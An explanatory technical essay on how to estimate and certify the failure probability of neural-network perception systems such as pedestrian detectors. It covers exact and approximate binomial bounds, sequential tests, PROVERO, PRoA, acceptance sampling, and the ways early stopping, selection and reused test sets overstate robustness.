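# Estimating the robustness of deployed perception systems, and the risk of overestimating it in certification

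## What robustness means for a perception system, and what a certificate claims

A perception system is software that turns sensor data, mostly camera images, into labels or detected objects. Cars use such systems to find pedestrians and read signs, and factory machines use them to stop when a hand comes too close. Robustness is the degree to which the output stays correct when something disturbs the input, such as fog, a dirty lens or a person trying to make the system fail. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are functions with millions of parameters set by training on example images. Nobody can tell from the parameters how often a network will fail, so engineers test it on a sample of inputs and estimate its failure rate from the results. If they underestimate that rate, a system can go into use that fails more often than anyone agreed to accept.

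An image classifier returns one label from a fixed list for the whole image, so its answer is easy to mark. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so marking it requires a rule for what counts as correct. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on driving scenes. In its check of the confidence scores, the paper counted a detection as correct when its class matched the label and its box overlapped the true box by more than 0.50 (the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together). The same detector would look more robust under a looser overlap rule. A detector can also trade more false alarms for fewer misses. In clear weather, Faster R-CNN found 59% of the labelled persons and YOLO11m found 55%, but only 35% of Faster R-CNN's "person" detections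 were correct, compared with 75% of YOLO11m's.

### What disturbs the input

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, sort disturbances by the stage at which they arise: the environment (fog, rain), the sensor and its optics (noise, poor focus), image processing (smoothing, compression) and data transfer. The origin matters because disturbances that look alike behave differently. Defocus depends on aperture and distance, and motion blur depends on how things move during the exposure, while smoothing by the camera's software is often the same across the image. A detector that copes with a benchmark's "Gaussian blur" may still fail under motion blur.

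Testers often produce the disturbances by formula. The fog in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is a blend:

new pixel = (1 − a) × old pixel + a × 255 × M

M is a smooth random pattern with values between 0 and 1, and a is the opacity, which the software draws uniformly from 0.4 to 0.8. A rule like this, which sets what disturbances occur and how often, is called a perturbation distribution, and every figure for robustness to random disturbances depends on one. The opacity range was a choice, and if the testers had drawn it from 0 to 0.4 instead, the same network would probably have scored better. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the accuracy of all four detectors tested fell steadily as the corruptions grew more severe.

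An attacker chooses changes to an image deliberately rather than at random. With access to the network, the attacker can compute how the scores respond to each pixel and then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that moves the scores toward a wrong label. The result is an adversarial example, an image that the network mislabels but that often looks unchanged to a human.

### Two definitions

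Let h be the network, x an image, y its correct label and ε a disturbance. A common measure of the size of ε, written ‖ε‖, is the largest change to any single pixel value; γ is the largest size allowed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, set two definitions side by side:

- **Worst-case robustness** at x = 1 if h(x + ε) = y for every ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ γ, and 0 otherwise.
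- **Probabilistic robustness** at x = P(h(x + ε) = y), where ε comes from the perturbation distribution ω.

The worst-case measure, also called adversarial robustness, is either 1 (robust) or 0 (not robust). The probabilistic measure is a proportion between 0 and 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives the failure probability for this image. If ω produces no perturbation larger than γ, the worst-case value cannot exceed the probabilistic one.

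The probabilistic measure goes back to Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They objected that a single counterexample settles the yes-or-no question of robustness without showing how fragile the network is. If there is no counterexample, proving so is usually infeasible for a network large enough to be useful in a vehicle. Most applications also tolerate some risk, so a manufacturer needs a failure probability that is below a threshold but not necessarily zero.

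This argument works well for accidental disturbances but poorly for deliberate attacks. Anderson and Sojoudi (2021) argue in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* that the two settings need separate methods. A worst-case figure may understate a network's robustness to random noise. A probabilistic guarantee may fail completely against an adversary, so relying on it there overstates robustness, possibly by a lot.

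Definitions of robustness also differ in whether the output must be correct. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, compares the disturbed output with the undisturbed output and ignores the correct label. By that definition, a classifier that labels a pedestrian as background in the clean image and keeps doing so under noise is perfectly robust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, reject this "robustly wrong" behaviour as meaningless. They are surely right for certification, because only a correct output helps the pedestrian.

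### 97% and 0% on the same image

A toy calculation with illustrative numbers shows how one network can be both 97% robust and 0% robust on the same image, with disturbances of the same size. The image is in colour and measures 32 × 32 pixels, so it has 3,072 brightness values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. The classifier multiplies each value by either +1 or −1, adds the results, and outputs "pedestrian" if the total is above zero. For this image the total is 963.

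If random noise moves each value independently by up to 16 steps, up or down, most of the moves cancel out. The total shifts with a standard deviation of 16 × √(3,072 / 3) = 512, so the margin of 963 is about 1.88 standard deviations. Only about 3% of the draws push the total below zero, so the probabilistic robustness is about 97%.

An attacker with the same allowance of 16 steps per value moves every value in the direction that lowers the total. Because none of these changes cancel, the total falls by 16 × 3,072 = 49,152, about fifty times the margin, and worst-case robustness is 0. A third of one step per value would have been enough to overcome the margin.

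Real networks are more complex, but the measured figures look much the same. Wang and colleagues tested ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Averaged over the test images, the network kept the right label under 97.21% of uniform random disturbances of at most 16 steps. The average fell to 0.00% for the disturbances that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, found within the same limit, so AutoAttack succeeded on practically every image.

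The 97.21% figure covers only the images that the network labels correctly without noise, which are 87.72% of the total. The product of the two figures shows that about 85% of all test images are labelled correctly both with and without noise. The chance of a wrong output on a randomly chosen, randomly disturbed image is therefore close to 15%, or slightly less if noise corrects some wrong labels. Anyone who treats 97% as the classifier's reliability understates its failure probability about fivefold, even though the measurement is correct.

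### From one image to the operating domain

Everything so far is local robustness, i.e. robustness around one input. A vehicle meets a great many inputs, and for these one needs global robustness, a term that Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found to have no agreed meaning. Some researchers require that no two similar inputs anywhere receive very different outputs. Applied to labels, this asks too much. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary between them, and some inputs lie right next to it. The more workable version averages local robustness over the inputs met in use:

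p = 1 − E[probabilistic robustness at x], where x comes from the distribution D of inputs in use

This p is the failure probability, the chance of a wrong output in one trial. A good average can hide a minority of inputs on which the system fails more often. Zhang and colleagues report that a normally trained ResNet-18 averaged 97.64% under uniform noise of about half the size used above, but only 89.82% of the images kept their label in at least 99% of the draws. The failures cluster on particular images, and if those images show people in dark clothing, the system is less reliable for those people than its average indicates.

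The distribution D has to match the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is approved for use, such as roads, weather and light. But the domain alone doesn't determine D. For example, "city streets, by day and by night" doesn't specify how much of the driving happens at night.

### A running example

An illustrative example is a pedestrian detector behind a car's windscreen. Its operating domain is city streets by day and by night. One trial is one encounter in which a pedestrian is in or about to enter the car's path and the car could still brake. The detector fails if it does not report the pedestrian in time for the car to brake. The acceptance limit, which is the highest failure probability at which a system may be approved, is p = 0.0001, or 1 missed encounter in 10,000. This number is invented for the example and comes from no standard. Engineers call the probability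 of failing in one trial a probability of failure per demand. Zhao recommends this measure for systems that respond to separate events and a failure rate per hour for systems that run continuously.

Suppose the detector misses 1 encounter in 20,000 by day and 1 in 2,000 at night. If a tenth of encounters happen at night, p is 0.95 in 10,000 and the detector meets the limit. If a fifth do, p is 1.4 in 10,000 and the same detector doesn't meet it.

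Published detection rates are far below 9,999 in 10,000, but they are measured per image, and an encounter lasts for many images, so a person missed in one may be detected in the next. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m found 55% of labelled persons, counting each person separately in each image. The rate was 36% on night images for a detector trained only on clear daytime scenes, though the night images also came from a different dataset, so darkness may not explain the whole drop. If misses were independent, a detection rate of 55% per image would put the chance of missing a person in twelve images in a row below 1 in 10,000. But misses are not independent, because a dark coat that makes a person hard to detect in one image does so in the others too, so a calculation that assumes independence will overstate robustness.

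### True value, estimate, bound and proof

The "robustness" of a system can mean four different things, and substituting one for another causes much confusion in certification.

The **true value** is the p defined above. Zhao explains such a probability as a limiting relative frequency, the share that one would approach by repeating independent trials forever. Webb and colleagues write it as an integral:

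p = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] q(x) dx

Here q is the probability density of the inputs, and s(x) is a function that is zero or more exactly when the output is wrong. For a classifier, s is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. The integral is the total probability of the inputs on which the system fails. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real network.

A **point estimate** replaces the integral with the number of failures divided by the number of trials. If the pedestrian detector misses 1 of 20,000 test encounters, the estimate is 0.5 in 10,000, half the acceptance limit. The true failure rate may well be higher.

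An **upper bound at confidence 1 − α** is also calculated from the sample, using a rule whose result falls below the true failure probability in at most a share α of repeated tests. For the same 1 miss in 20,000, the usual 95% upper bound is about 2.4 in 10,000, so the test that looked like a comfortable pass does not show that the detector meets the limit. The 95% describes the rule over repeated tests; any single bound is either above the true value or below it, and the tester can't tell which.

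A **proof** comes from formal verification, the mathematical analysis of the network itself, and involves no sample or confidence level. Formal verification can show that no disturbance up to a given size changes the output for a given image. A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property true. Running random tests for longer doesn't produce a proof. As Webb and colleagues point out, one failing input establishes that failures exist, while a search that finds none gives only a statistical estimate. A proof covers only the set of inputs that someone has specified. This can be done for every change of up to 16 steps to a particular photograph, but not yet for every pedestrian on a wet night.

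A certificate states a guarantee about robustness, which may be a bound or a proof, and the conditions under which it holds. Anderson and Sojoudi construct a lower bound on the probability that the output is safe, which holds with high confidence over the random samples used to compute it. They contrast it with an earlier sampling method that approximates the same probability but guarantees nothing. For the running example, a certificate would have to name the version of the detector, the mix of encounters, the definition of a miss, the figure of 1 in 10,000 and the confidence level. If it leaves out the mix of encounters, a reader will take a daytime result for a general one. A certificate is different from an approval, which is a regulator's decision and may depend on many other things.

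An overestimate of robustness puts the system's failure probability too low, and an underestimate puts it too high. An overestimate can put a detector on the road that misses more pedestrians than the limit allows, and the error may go unnoticed until someone is injured. An underestimate adds expense and delay and may keep a useful system out of service for a while, but further testing can correct it before the detector causes an injury.

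## Counting failures in random trials: estimates, bounds and sample sizes

Suppose a test team puts the pedestrian detector through n encounters and counts k misses. To turn this count into a statement about the failure probability p, the team needs independent trials, which is why it counts whole encounters and not single images, and it must draw them from the distribution that p refers to. Under these conditions k follows the binomial distribution:

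P(exactly k failures) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail.

### The exact bound

To find an upper bound on p, the team takes a candidate value and calculates how often a detector with that failure probability would produce k failures or fewer. If the answer is α or less, the team discards the candidate. The bound lies where the discarding starts:

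p_U = the value of p at which P(k or fewer failures in n trials) = α

Clopper and Pearson published this bound in 1934. It holds with at least the stated confidence for every possible p. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) compared the methods that software tools use to estimate probabilities from simulation runs, and recommended this one.

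If the detector never fails, the calculation is short. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to α gives

p_U = 1 − α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05. To bring p_U to the acceptance limit of 0.0001, the team needs n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or 29,956 encounters without a miss. For small p, p_U is very nearly ln(1/α)/n, and ln 20 is 2.996, so engineers use the "rule of three": after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

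Every miss makes the test longer. These are the numbers of encounters that bring the exact 95% bound down to 1 in 10,000:

| Misses | Encounters needed | Point estimate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 0 |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 0.21 |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 0.32 |
| 5 | about 105,000 | 0.48 |
| 10 | about 170,000 | 0.59 |
| 100 | about 1,180,000 | 0.85 |

A detector that is only slightly better than the limit needs a very long test, because the upper bound on its failure rate has to come close to the estimate before it drops below the limit.

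The exact bound is slightly conservative. Because failures come in whole numbers, its coverage cannot be exactly 95% for every p, and it usually covers the true value more often than that. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, removes the excess by adding a random number to the calculation. The coverage is then exactly 1 − α, but two teams with identical test results would report different bounds, and after a test without failures one team in twenty would report a bound of zero. That would be hard to defend in a certificate, and the bound without the random number is only slightly more conservative.

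### Why zero failures do not show p = 0

A detector exactly at the limit gets through 10,000 encounters without a miss 37% of the time (0.9999^10,000). A clean record of that length is therefore weak evidence that the detector meets the limit, let alone that it never fails. The formula also never gives zero, since α^(1/n) is below 1 for every finite n. Researchers in Voráček's field usually take 100,000 samples with α = 0.001. With those settings, the bound on the failure probability can't fall below about 0.7 in 10,000, even if every sample succeeds. For much smaller limits, testers have to steer their trials toward the failures.

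### The normal approximation

Many textbooks replace the binomial distribution with a bell curve. Writing p̂ for the estimate k/n, the 95% upper bound becomes

p̂ + 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 1 miss in 20,000 encounters, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 1.3 in 10,000, while the exact bound is 2.4 in 10,000. For no misses, the approximation gives zero, however many encounters the team ran. It uses the observed failure rate, p̂, both as the estimate and to calculate the margin. If a sample happens to contain too few failures, the estimate is therefore too low and the margin too narrow, and both errors overstate robustness.

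With this formula, a detector that missed once in 26,450 encounters would pass. But a detector with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 produces one miss or none in 26% of such tests, so the supposed 95% bound falls below the true value about five times as often as it should. With 100 failures, the approximation is harmless because it differs from the exact bound by less than 2%.

Budde and colleagues also class several refinements of the formula as unsound, including the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals. These reach the stated confidence only on average over all values of p. A corrected Wilson interval does better, but they note that it still falls short at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1, which is the range relevant to certification.

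### Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds

Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent trials whose results lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so it also covers graded scores such as the overlap between two boxes. For failure counts it limits the chance that the estimate falls short of the truth by ε or more:

P(p̂ ≤ p − ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right side equal to α gives the upper bound p̂ + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). This bound is sound but very loose for small p. With no misses, the team needs ln 20 / (2 × 0.0001²), or about 150 million, encounters to show that p is at most 0.0001, compared with 29,956 using the exact bound. After 29,956 clean encounters, Hoeffding's bound is still 71 in 10,000.

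Hoeffding's inequality requires more trials than necessary because it doesn't take into account how small p is. The spread of a pass-or-fail result depends on its variance, p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5. The inequality has to hold there too, so its margin is wide enough for a coin toss. At our limit of p = 0.0001, the variance is 2,500 times smaller, and failures are so rare that a long run without any is already informative. For a test with no failures, the inequality requires 1/(2p) times as many trials as necessary, which is 5,000 times as many at our limit but only 10 times as many at a limit of 5%.

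Chernoff bounds use the size of p. They too require independent trials, each with a result of 0 or 1. A common simplified form for the lower tail is

P(p̂ ≤ p − η) ≤ e^(−nη²/(2p))

In a clean test the estimate is zero, so η equals p and the right side becomes e^(−np/2). The team then needs about 60,000 clean encounters, twice as many as the exact bound requires. Such formulas saved a lot of work before computers, but software now finds the exact bound instantly, so there is little reason to use anything else for a fixed number of pass-or-fail trials. Researchers have been slow to adopt it. Of the fifteen entries in Zhao's table of robustness estimators, six use Hoeffding- or Chernoff-type inequalities and none lists the exact binomial bound.

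### Stopping when the result looks good

All the bounds so far assume that the team fixes n before it sees any results. Suppose it plans for 29,956 encounters and the detector misses one. According to the table above, 47,400 encounters are enough with one miss, so the team extends the test to that number. It extends the test again to 63,000 after a second miss and to 77,500 after a third. This gives the detector four chances to pass, each with a 5% risk of error. A detector with a miss rate just above the limit passes this procedure in nearly 11% of repetitions.

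The longer a tester can keep sampling before deciding to stop, the more likely a bound designed for a fixed sample size is to fail. In *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016) developed bounds that stay valid when the number of samples depends on the data. To show the need for them, they simulated 1,000 random walks with no drift and compared them with the 95% confidence line that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a fixed number of steps. About 25% of the walks crossed that line at some point before step 100,000. They also proved that a tester who can keep sampling forever is certain to see a crossing.

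Even an exact test can exceed its stated error rate if it is repeated as the sample grows. In *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, Mu and Lim (2024) tested whether fewer than 1 in 10,000 small disturbances to each image change a classifier's output. They enlarged the sample until the exact binomial test rejected on one side or the other, and they describe no correction for the repeated tests. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, they report that at least 84.20% of images meet the limit. The procedure probably still gives the right result for images far from the limit, but close to it the error rate is higher than the stated α, and some of those errors pass images that should fail.

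Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough causes the same problem, because its width depends on the estimate. Budde and colleagues therefore reject a Clopper-Pearson interval that the tester recomputes after every sample.

### Tests that allow early stopping

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, compares the limit, 0.0001, with a lower value that the team chooses in advance, such as 0.00005. After each encounter, the team divides the probability of the results so far if p were 0.00005 by their probability if p were 0.0001. It accepts the detector when this ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20. If the true p is at or above the limit, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. Each encounter without a miss multiplies the ratio by about 1.00005, and each miss halves it. A test with no misses therefore takes about 60,000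 encounters, and each miss adds about 13,900.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, that all contain p simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. It does not need the second value, and the team may check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

The simplest construction uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several errors is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If the team may look at the results at most T times, it allows each look an error probability of α/T. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) applies this to Hoeffding's inequality, where ln(T/α) replaces ln(1/α). Voráček instead recomputes the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 trials and so on, and gives the look after 2^j trials an error probability of α/(j(j + 1)). These probabilities add up to no more than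 α even if the test never ends, and the intervals are wider than fixed-sample ones by only a slowly growing amount.

He also describes a construction based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets on the result of every trial, at odds that are fair if the failure probability is p. If p is the true value, the gambler has no expected gain, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever holding 20 coins to 1 in 20. Once the gambler does hold 20 coins, the team can discard this value of p. After H failures in t trials, the gambler stakes a share (H + 0.5)/(t + 1) of the money on a failure and the rest on a success. This stake doesn't depend on p, so one calculation covers every candidate value. (The ratio in Wald's test is the fortune of a gambler who always stakes the same share.)

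Voráček tested these methods on a task from randomized smoothing, which builds worst-case certificates from random samples. The task was to decide, for each CIFAR-10 image, whether a probability lies above a given threshold. At the smallest of three certification radii, betting took 531 samples on average and the doubling scheme 635, while an earlier method with four fixed stages took 1,976. The savings come from the easy cases. For example, a detector that misses 1 encounter in 100 would fail our limit after a few hundred encounters, so we could skip the other 29,000.

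### PROVERO

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a sequential algorithm based on Chernoff bounds. The user sets a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "Yes" if p ≤ θ and "No" if p > θ + η. It gives no guarantee when θ < p ≤ θ + η.

Its building block is a test that separates two values, θ₁ and the larger θ₂. The test draws

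N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

random inputs and compares the share of failures with a cut-off between the two values. N shrinks quickly as the values move apart, so PROVERO tries the cheap tests first:

1. It tests 0 against θ. If the result is "Yes", p is below θ and the algorithm stops.
2. It tests θ + η against 1. If the result is "No", p is too high and the algorithm stops.
3. Otherwise it halves both gaps, moving the outer values toward the threshold, and repeats the tests.
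4. When the gaps have shrunk to η, it makes a final test of θ against θ + η.

PROVERO skips any gap that is already no wider than η at the start. Each test may give a wrong answer, so PROVERO divides δ by the largest number of tests it could need, which is the union bound again.

On 33 networks for handwritten digits, with θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, PROVERO needed a median of 83,121 samples per image, on average 687 times fewer than direct estimation with a Chernoff bound. With θ and η both at 0.01 it needed 27 times fewer, and on five much larger networks for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, 74 times fewer. The comparison overstates the algorithm's advantage, because the baseline takes 12 × ln(1/δ)/η² samples, about 55 million, and Hoeffding's inequality would need a sixth of that. An exact binomial test with a fixed sample gives the same two guarantees with about 10,600 samples,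 passing the network if it fails at most four times.

For certification, the more important answer is "Yes", which rules out only failure probabilities above θ + η. In the digit experiment, θ + η is 0.0011, eleven times θ, so anyone who reads "Yes" as "at most 1 in 10,000" may overstate robustness considerably. To enforce a limit of 0.0001, the user has to choose values of θ and η that sum to 0.0001.

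Baluta and colleagues also wrongly state their Chernoff bound for the upper tail for every η below 1. It holds only for η up to the true mean, and their own settings go beyond that. This error weakens the guarantee that a good network gets a "Yes", but not the guarantee against passing a bad one, which relies on the lower tail, where the bound is correct.

### PRoA

*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) applies the adaptive bound of Zhao, Zhou and colleagues to realistic image changes, such as rotation, blur and colour shifts. It sets a tolerated failure share τ for each image. The algorithm draws a random change, for example an angle of rotation, and runs the network on the result. It counts a success if every class score moves by less than half the gap between the original image's two highest scores. A success guarantees that the label stays the same, but the algorithm also counts some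 harmless changes as failures, which makes the network look less robust than it is.

After n draws, with a success share of μ̂, PRoA calculates the margin

ε(n) = √((0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n)

It certifies the image if μ̂ − ε(n) ≥ 1 − τ, stops without certifying it if μ̂ + ε(n) < 1 − τ, and otherwise draws again. The double-logarithm term is the extra margin needed to allow stopping at any time, and it grows very slowly.

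With τ = 5% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, PRoA needed an average of between 2,420 and 9,950 samples per image for four ImageNet networks. Blur took the fewest samples for each network, and few blurred images passed. Zhang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 images shifted sideways or up and down, with δ = 10⁻⁴ for both PRoA and an earlier sampling method. PRoA certified 79.4% of images for an ordinarily trained network, while the earlier method certified 66.6% and so understated the network's robustness.

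These sample counts are manageable only because the tolerance is so generous. Zhang and colleagues call 5% widely accepted in practice, but it is 500 times the limit in our example. For the limit of 0.0001 at 95% confidence, the formulas in this section give the following numbers of encounters without a miss:

| Method | When the team may stop | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound | at the planned number | 29,956 |
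| Wald's test against 0.00005 | any time | about 60,000 |
| Betting | any time | about 93,000 |
| Exact bound at doubling points | after 2, 4, 8, … | 131,072 |
| PROVERO with θ = 0.00009, η = 0.00001 | after each test | about 136,000 |
| Exact bound, union bound over 150,000 looks | any time | about 149,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | at the planned number | about 150 million |
| PRoA | any time | about 665 million |

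The option to stop early makes the required length of a test with no failures two to five times as long. Using Hoeffding's inequality makes it 5,000 times as long, and PRoA's margin combines the two. None of these methods overstates robustness if the trials are independent, but a team that uses a method from the bottom of the table may never finish testing a detector that is good enough to approve.

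## The pass decision: approving an unsafe system or rejecting a safe one

A regulator deciding whether to approve the pedestrian detector needs a rule that turns a test result into a yes or a no. Manufacturers face the same problem when they decide whether to accept a batch of parts, and their methods carry over directly. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, describes the simplest kind, an (n, c) plan, in which the manufacturer inspects n randomly chosen items and rejects the batch if more than c are defective. For the detector, the items are encounters and the defects are misses.

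Such a plan can lead to a false acceptance, which approves a system whose failure probability exceeds the acceptance limit, or a false rejection, which refuses a system that meets the limit. Quality engineers call the probability of a false acceptance the consumer's risk, because the buyer ends up with the bad batch, and the probability of a false rejection the producer's risk. Both risks depend on the system's true failure probability p, so the operating characteristic (OC) curve plots the probability of passing against p. An ideal test would pass every system that meets the limit and reject all others. In practice, the probability of passing falls gradually as p increases, and a longer test makes the curve steeper.

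### Two rules for the pedestrian detector

One obvious rule, the point-estimate rule, is to run 10,000 encounters and pass the detector if its observed miss rate is within the limit of 1 in 10,000, which allows one miss. The zero-miss rule instead requires 29,956 encounters without a miss, enough to bring the 95% upper bound on the miss rate down to the limit. The table gives five points on the OC curve of each rule and of two longer tests.

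| True misses per 10,000 | At most 1 miss in 10,000 | No miss in 29,956 | At most 1 miss in 47,400 | At most 17 misses in 255,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 74% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 22% | 32% | 90% |
| 1 (the limit) | 74% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.25% | 0.08% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A detector that misses twice as often as allowed averages two misses in 10,000 encounters. It has no misses in 13.5% of tests and exactly one in 27%, so it passes the point-estimate rule about 41% of the time. Its probability of passing the zero-miss rule is 0.9998^29,956, or 0.25%.

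But the zero-miss rule can also reject good detectors. A detector ten times better than required still has a 26% chance of failing the test by missing at least once in 29,956 encounters. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to be about 58 times better than the limit. Requiring confidence therefore makes the limit much stricter in practice, and a manufacturer who designs to the published figure will usually fail.

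Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, traces this problem in US defence testing to requirements that name only one level of performance. For a system exactly at that level, the risk of wrongly passing it and the risk of wrongly failing it add up to 1, so a 5% chance of passing means a 95% chance of failing. His example is a test of 50 trials for a system that may fail 10% of the time. If the test allows two failures, a system that fails 5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 54% chance of passing. If the test allows one failure, that chance falls to 28%.

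He addresses this by naming two miss rates, one that should pass and one that should fail, and choosing n and c to suit both. If a detector with 0.5 misses per 10,000 encounters should pass at least 90% of the time, and one at the limit at most 5% of the time, the test needs about 255,000 encounters, more than eight times as many as the zero-miss test, and may allow 17 misses. If the rate that should pass is instead 0.1 per 10,000, 47,400 encounters with one allowed miss are enough.

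### Who carries the burden of proof

Statisticians treat the pass decision as a test of a null hypothesis, which is kept unless the data contradict it. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses "the network is robust" as the null hypothesis. The significance level then limits how often the test rejects a robust network, and the tester has to control the chance of accepting a non-robust one separately.

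Suppose the null hypothesis is that the detector is safe, and we test it on 1,000 encounters at a significance level of 5%. A detector exactly at our limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters would miss at least once in 9.5% of such tests, so one miss isn't enough evidence to reject it. The test therefore passes any detector with at most one miss, and a detector ten times worse than the limit passes 74% of the time. If the null hypothesis is instead that the detector is unsafe, no detector can pass a test of 1,000 encounters, because even zero misses gives an upper bound of about 30 misses in 10,000.

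The terms "type I" and "type II" do not by themselves identify the error that approves an unsafe system, because their meaning depends on the null hypothesis. Voráček calls falsely claiming robustness a type-1 error, while *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* calls it a type II error. Truett describes a similar reversal between factory sampling, which assumes that the batch is good, and defence testing, which assumes that the system falls short. A certificate that gives "α = 0.01" therefore has to state which error happens at most 1% of the time. The stated null hypothesis does not always show which claim needs evidence. In PRoA, Zhang and colleagues also use "robust" as the null hypothesis, but their algorithm certifies an image only when the lower bound on its robustness clears the target, so robustness still has to be demonstrated.

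A test can limit both errors if it leaves a gap between the levels, as PROVERO does. In statistical verification, this gap is called an indifference region. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018) uses one with Wald's sequential test to certify a classifier's accuracy and its rates of false alarms and misses. *SOCRATES* (2020), a platform for analysing neural networks, also applies Wald's test and centres the region on the target. For our detector, a target of 99.99% with a margin of 0.005 percentage points either way would give a region from 0.5 to 1.5 misses per 10,000. A detector with 1.4 could pass, and under the test's definition this would not count as an error. So, as with PROVERO, the whole region has to lie on the safe side of the limit.

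### How selection flatters a detector

The point estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true value over many repetitions of a fixed test. This is no longer true if the average includes only the tests that the detector passed.

Over all tests of the detector with 2 misses per 10,000, the estimates average the true rate. Under the point-estimate rule, however, the detector passes only the tests with no miss or one miss. One miss is twice as common as none, so the estimates from passed tests average 0.67 per 10,000, a third of the true rate. Because certificates come from passed tests, they would overstate this detector's robustness threefold, even though every miss was counted correctly. Truett warns that a sampling plan supports only a decision to accept or reject, however good the result looks.

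Choosing the best of many models has the same effect. Suppose a team trains twenty versions, each of which misses 2 encounters in 10,000 on average, and tests each on a separate set of 10,000 encounters. The chance that at least one version has no misses is about 95%, and the team will want to submit that version. If the versions do differ in quality, picking the one with the fewest misses is sensible and will often find a better detector, but its score will still be too good on average. Testing the chosen version on encounters that had no influence on the choice, and reporting only that result, corrects this.

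### Second attempts and reused test sets

A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the zero-miss test on each attempt. In twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. This chance is the same whether one manufacturer tries twenty times or twenty manufacturers try once each, but a single manufacturer can leave its failures unreported. For worse detectors, the chance of passing depends heavily on the rule. A detector at twice the limit has about a 5% chance of passing the zero-miss test at least once in twenty attempts, but a 93% chance of passing at least once in five attempts under the point-estimate rule.

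In Voráček's terms, a team that has finished a fixed test has used up its failure budget α and can't run another. But it can divide the budget among several attempts in advance. With twenty attempts, each gets 0.25% and requires about 59,900 clean encounters. That is only twice the original number, because the length of the test grows with the logarithm of 1/α. If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, attempt j can get α/(j(j + 1)), the schedule he uses for repeated looks at one sample. The first attempt then needs about 36,900 clean encounters, the second 47,900 and the third 54,800. Either scheme works only if every attempt counts, including abandoned ones, so a regulator would want manufacturers to register each test before it starts.

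Staged tests are also legitimate if the rule for continuing is set before the first result, because the tester can then calculate the plan's risks. In the double sampling plans NIST describes, for example, the first sample may lead to acceptance, rejection or a second sample. If a second sample is taken, the decision is based on both samples together.

Reusing a test set is harder to correct for. Recorded encounters are expensive, so a team will be tempted to test each new version on the old recordings. Say the detector misses 12 of 59,900 encounters. The engineers study those 12, add similar scenes to the training data, and run the test again with no misses. The detector may have become a little better in general, or it may have learned to handle those 12 scenes. The upper bound of 1 in 10,000 no longer holds, because it assumes that the test encounters did not influence the detector. A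 team can also invalidate the bound without looking at the images, by keeping every change that lowers the number of misses.

The recordings can be reused safely if an independent tester keeps them, answers only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass. Every answer before that is "fail", so the manufacturer would submit the same sequence of versions whatever the recordings contain. If the chance of a false acceptance is limited to 0.25% per version, the union bound limits the total chance to 5% for twenty versions, even when all of them are tested on the same encounters. This guarantee would no longer hold if the tester also gave the manufacturer a list of the missed pedestrians, so the engineers should get the list they need from a separate set of recordings.

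### Why a false acceptance may be the worse error

All these remedies make tests longer and harder to pass. The argument for them is that approving an unsafe detector does more harm than rejecting a safe one.

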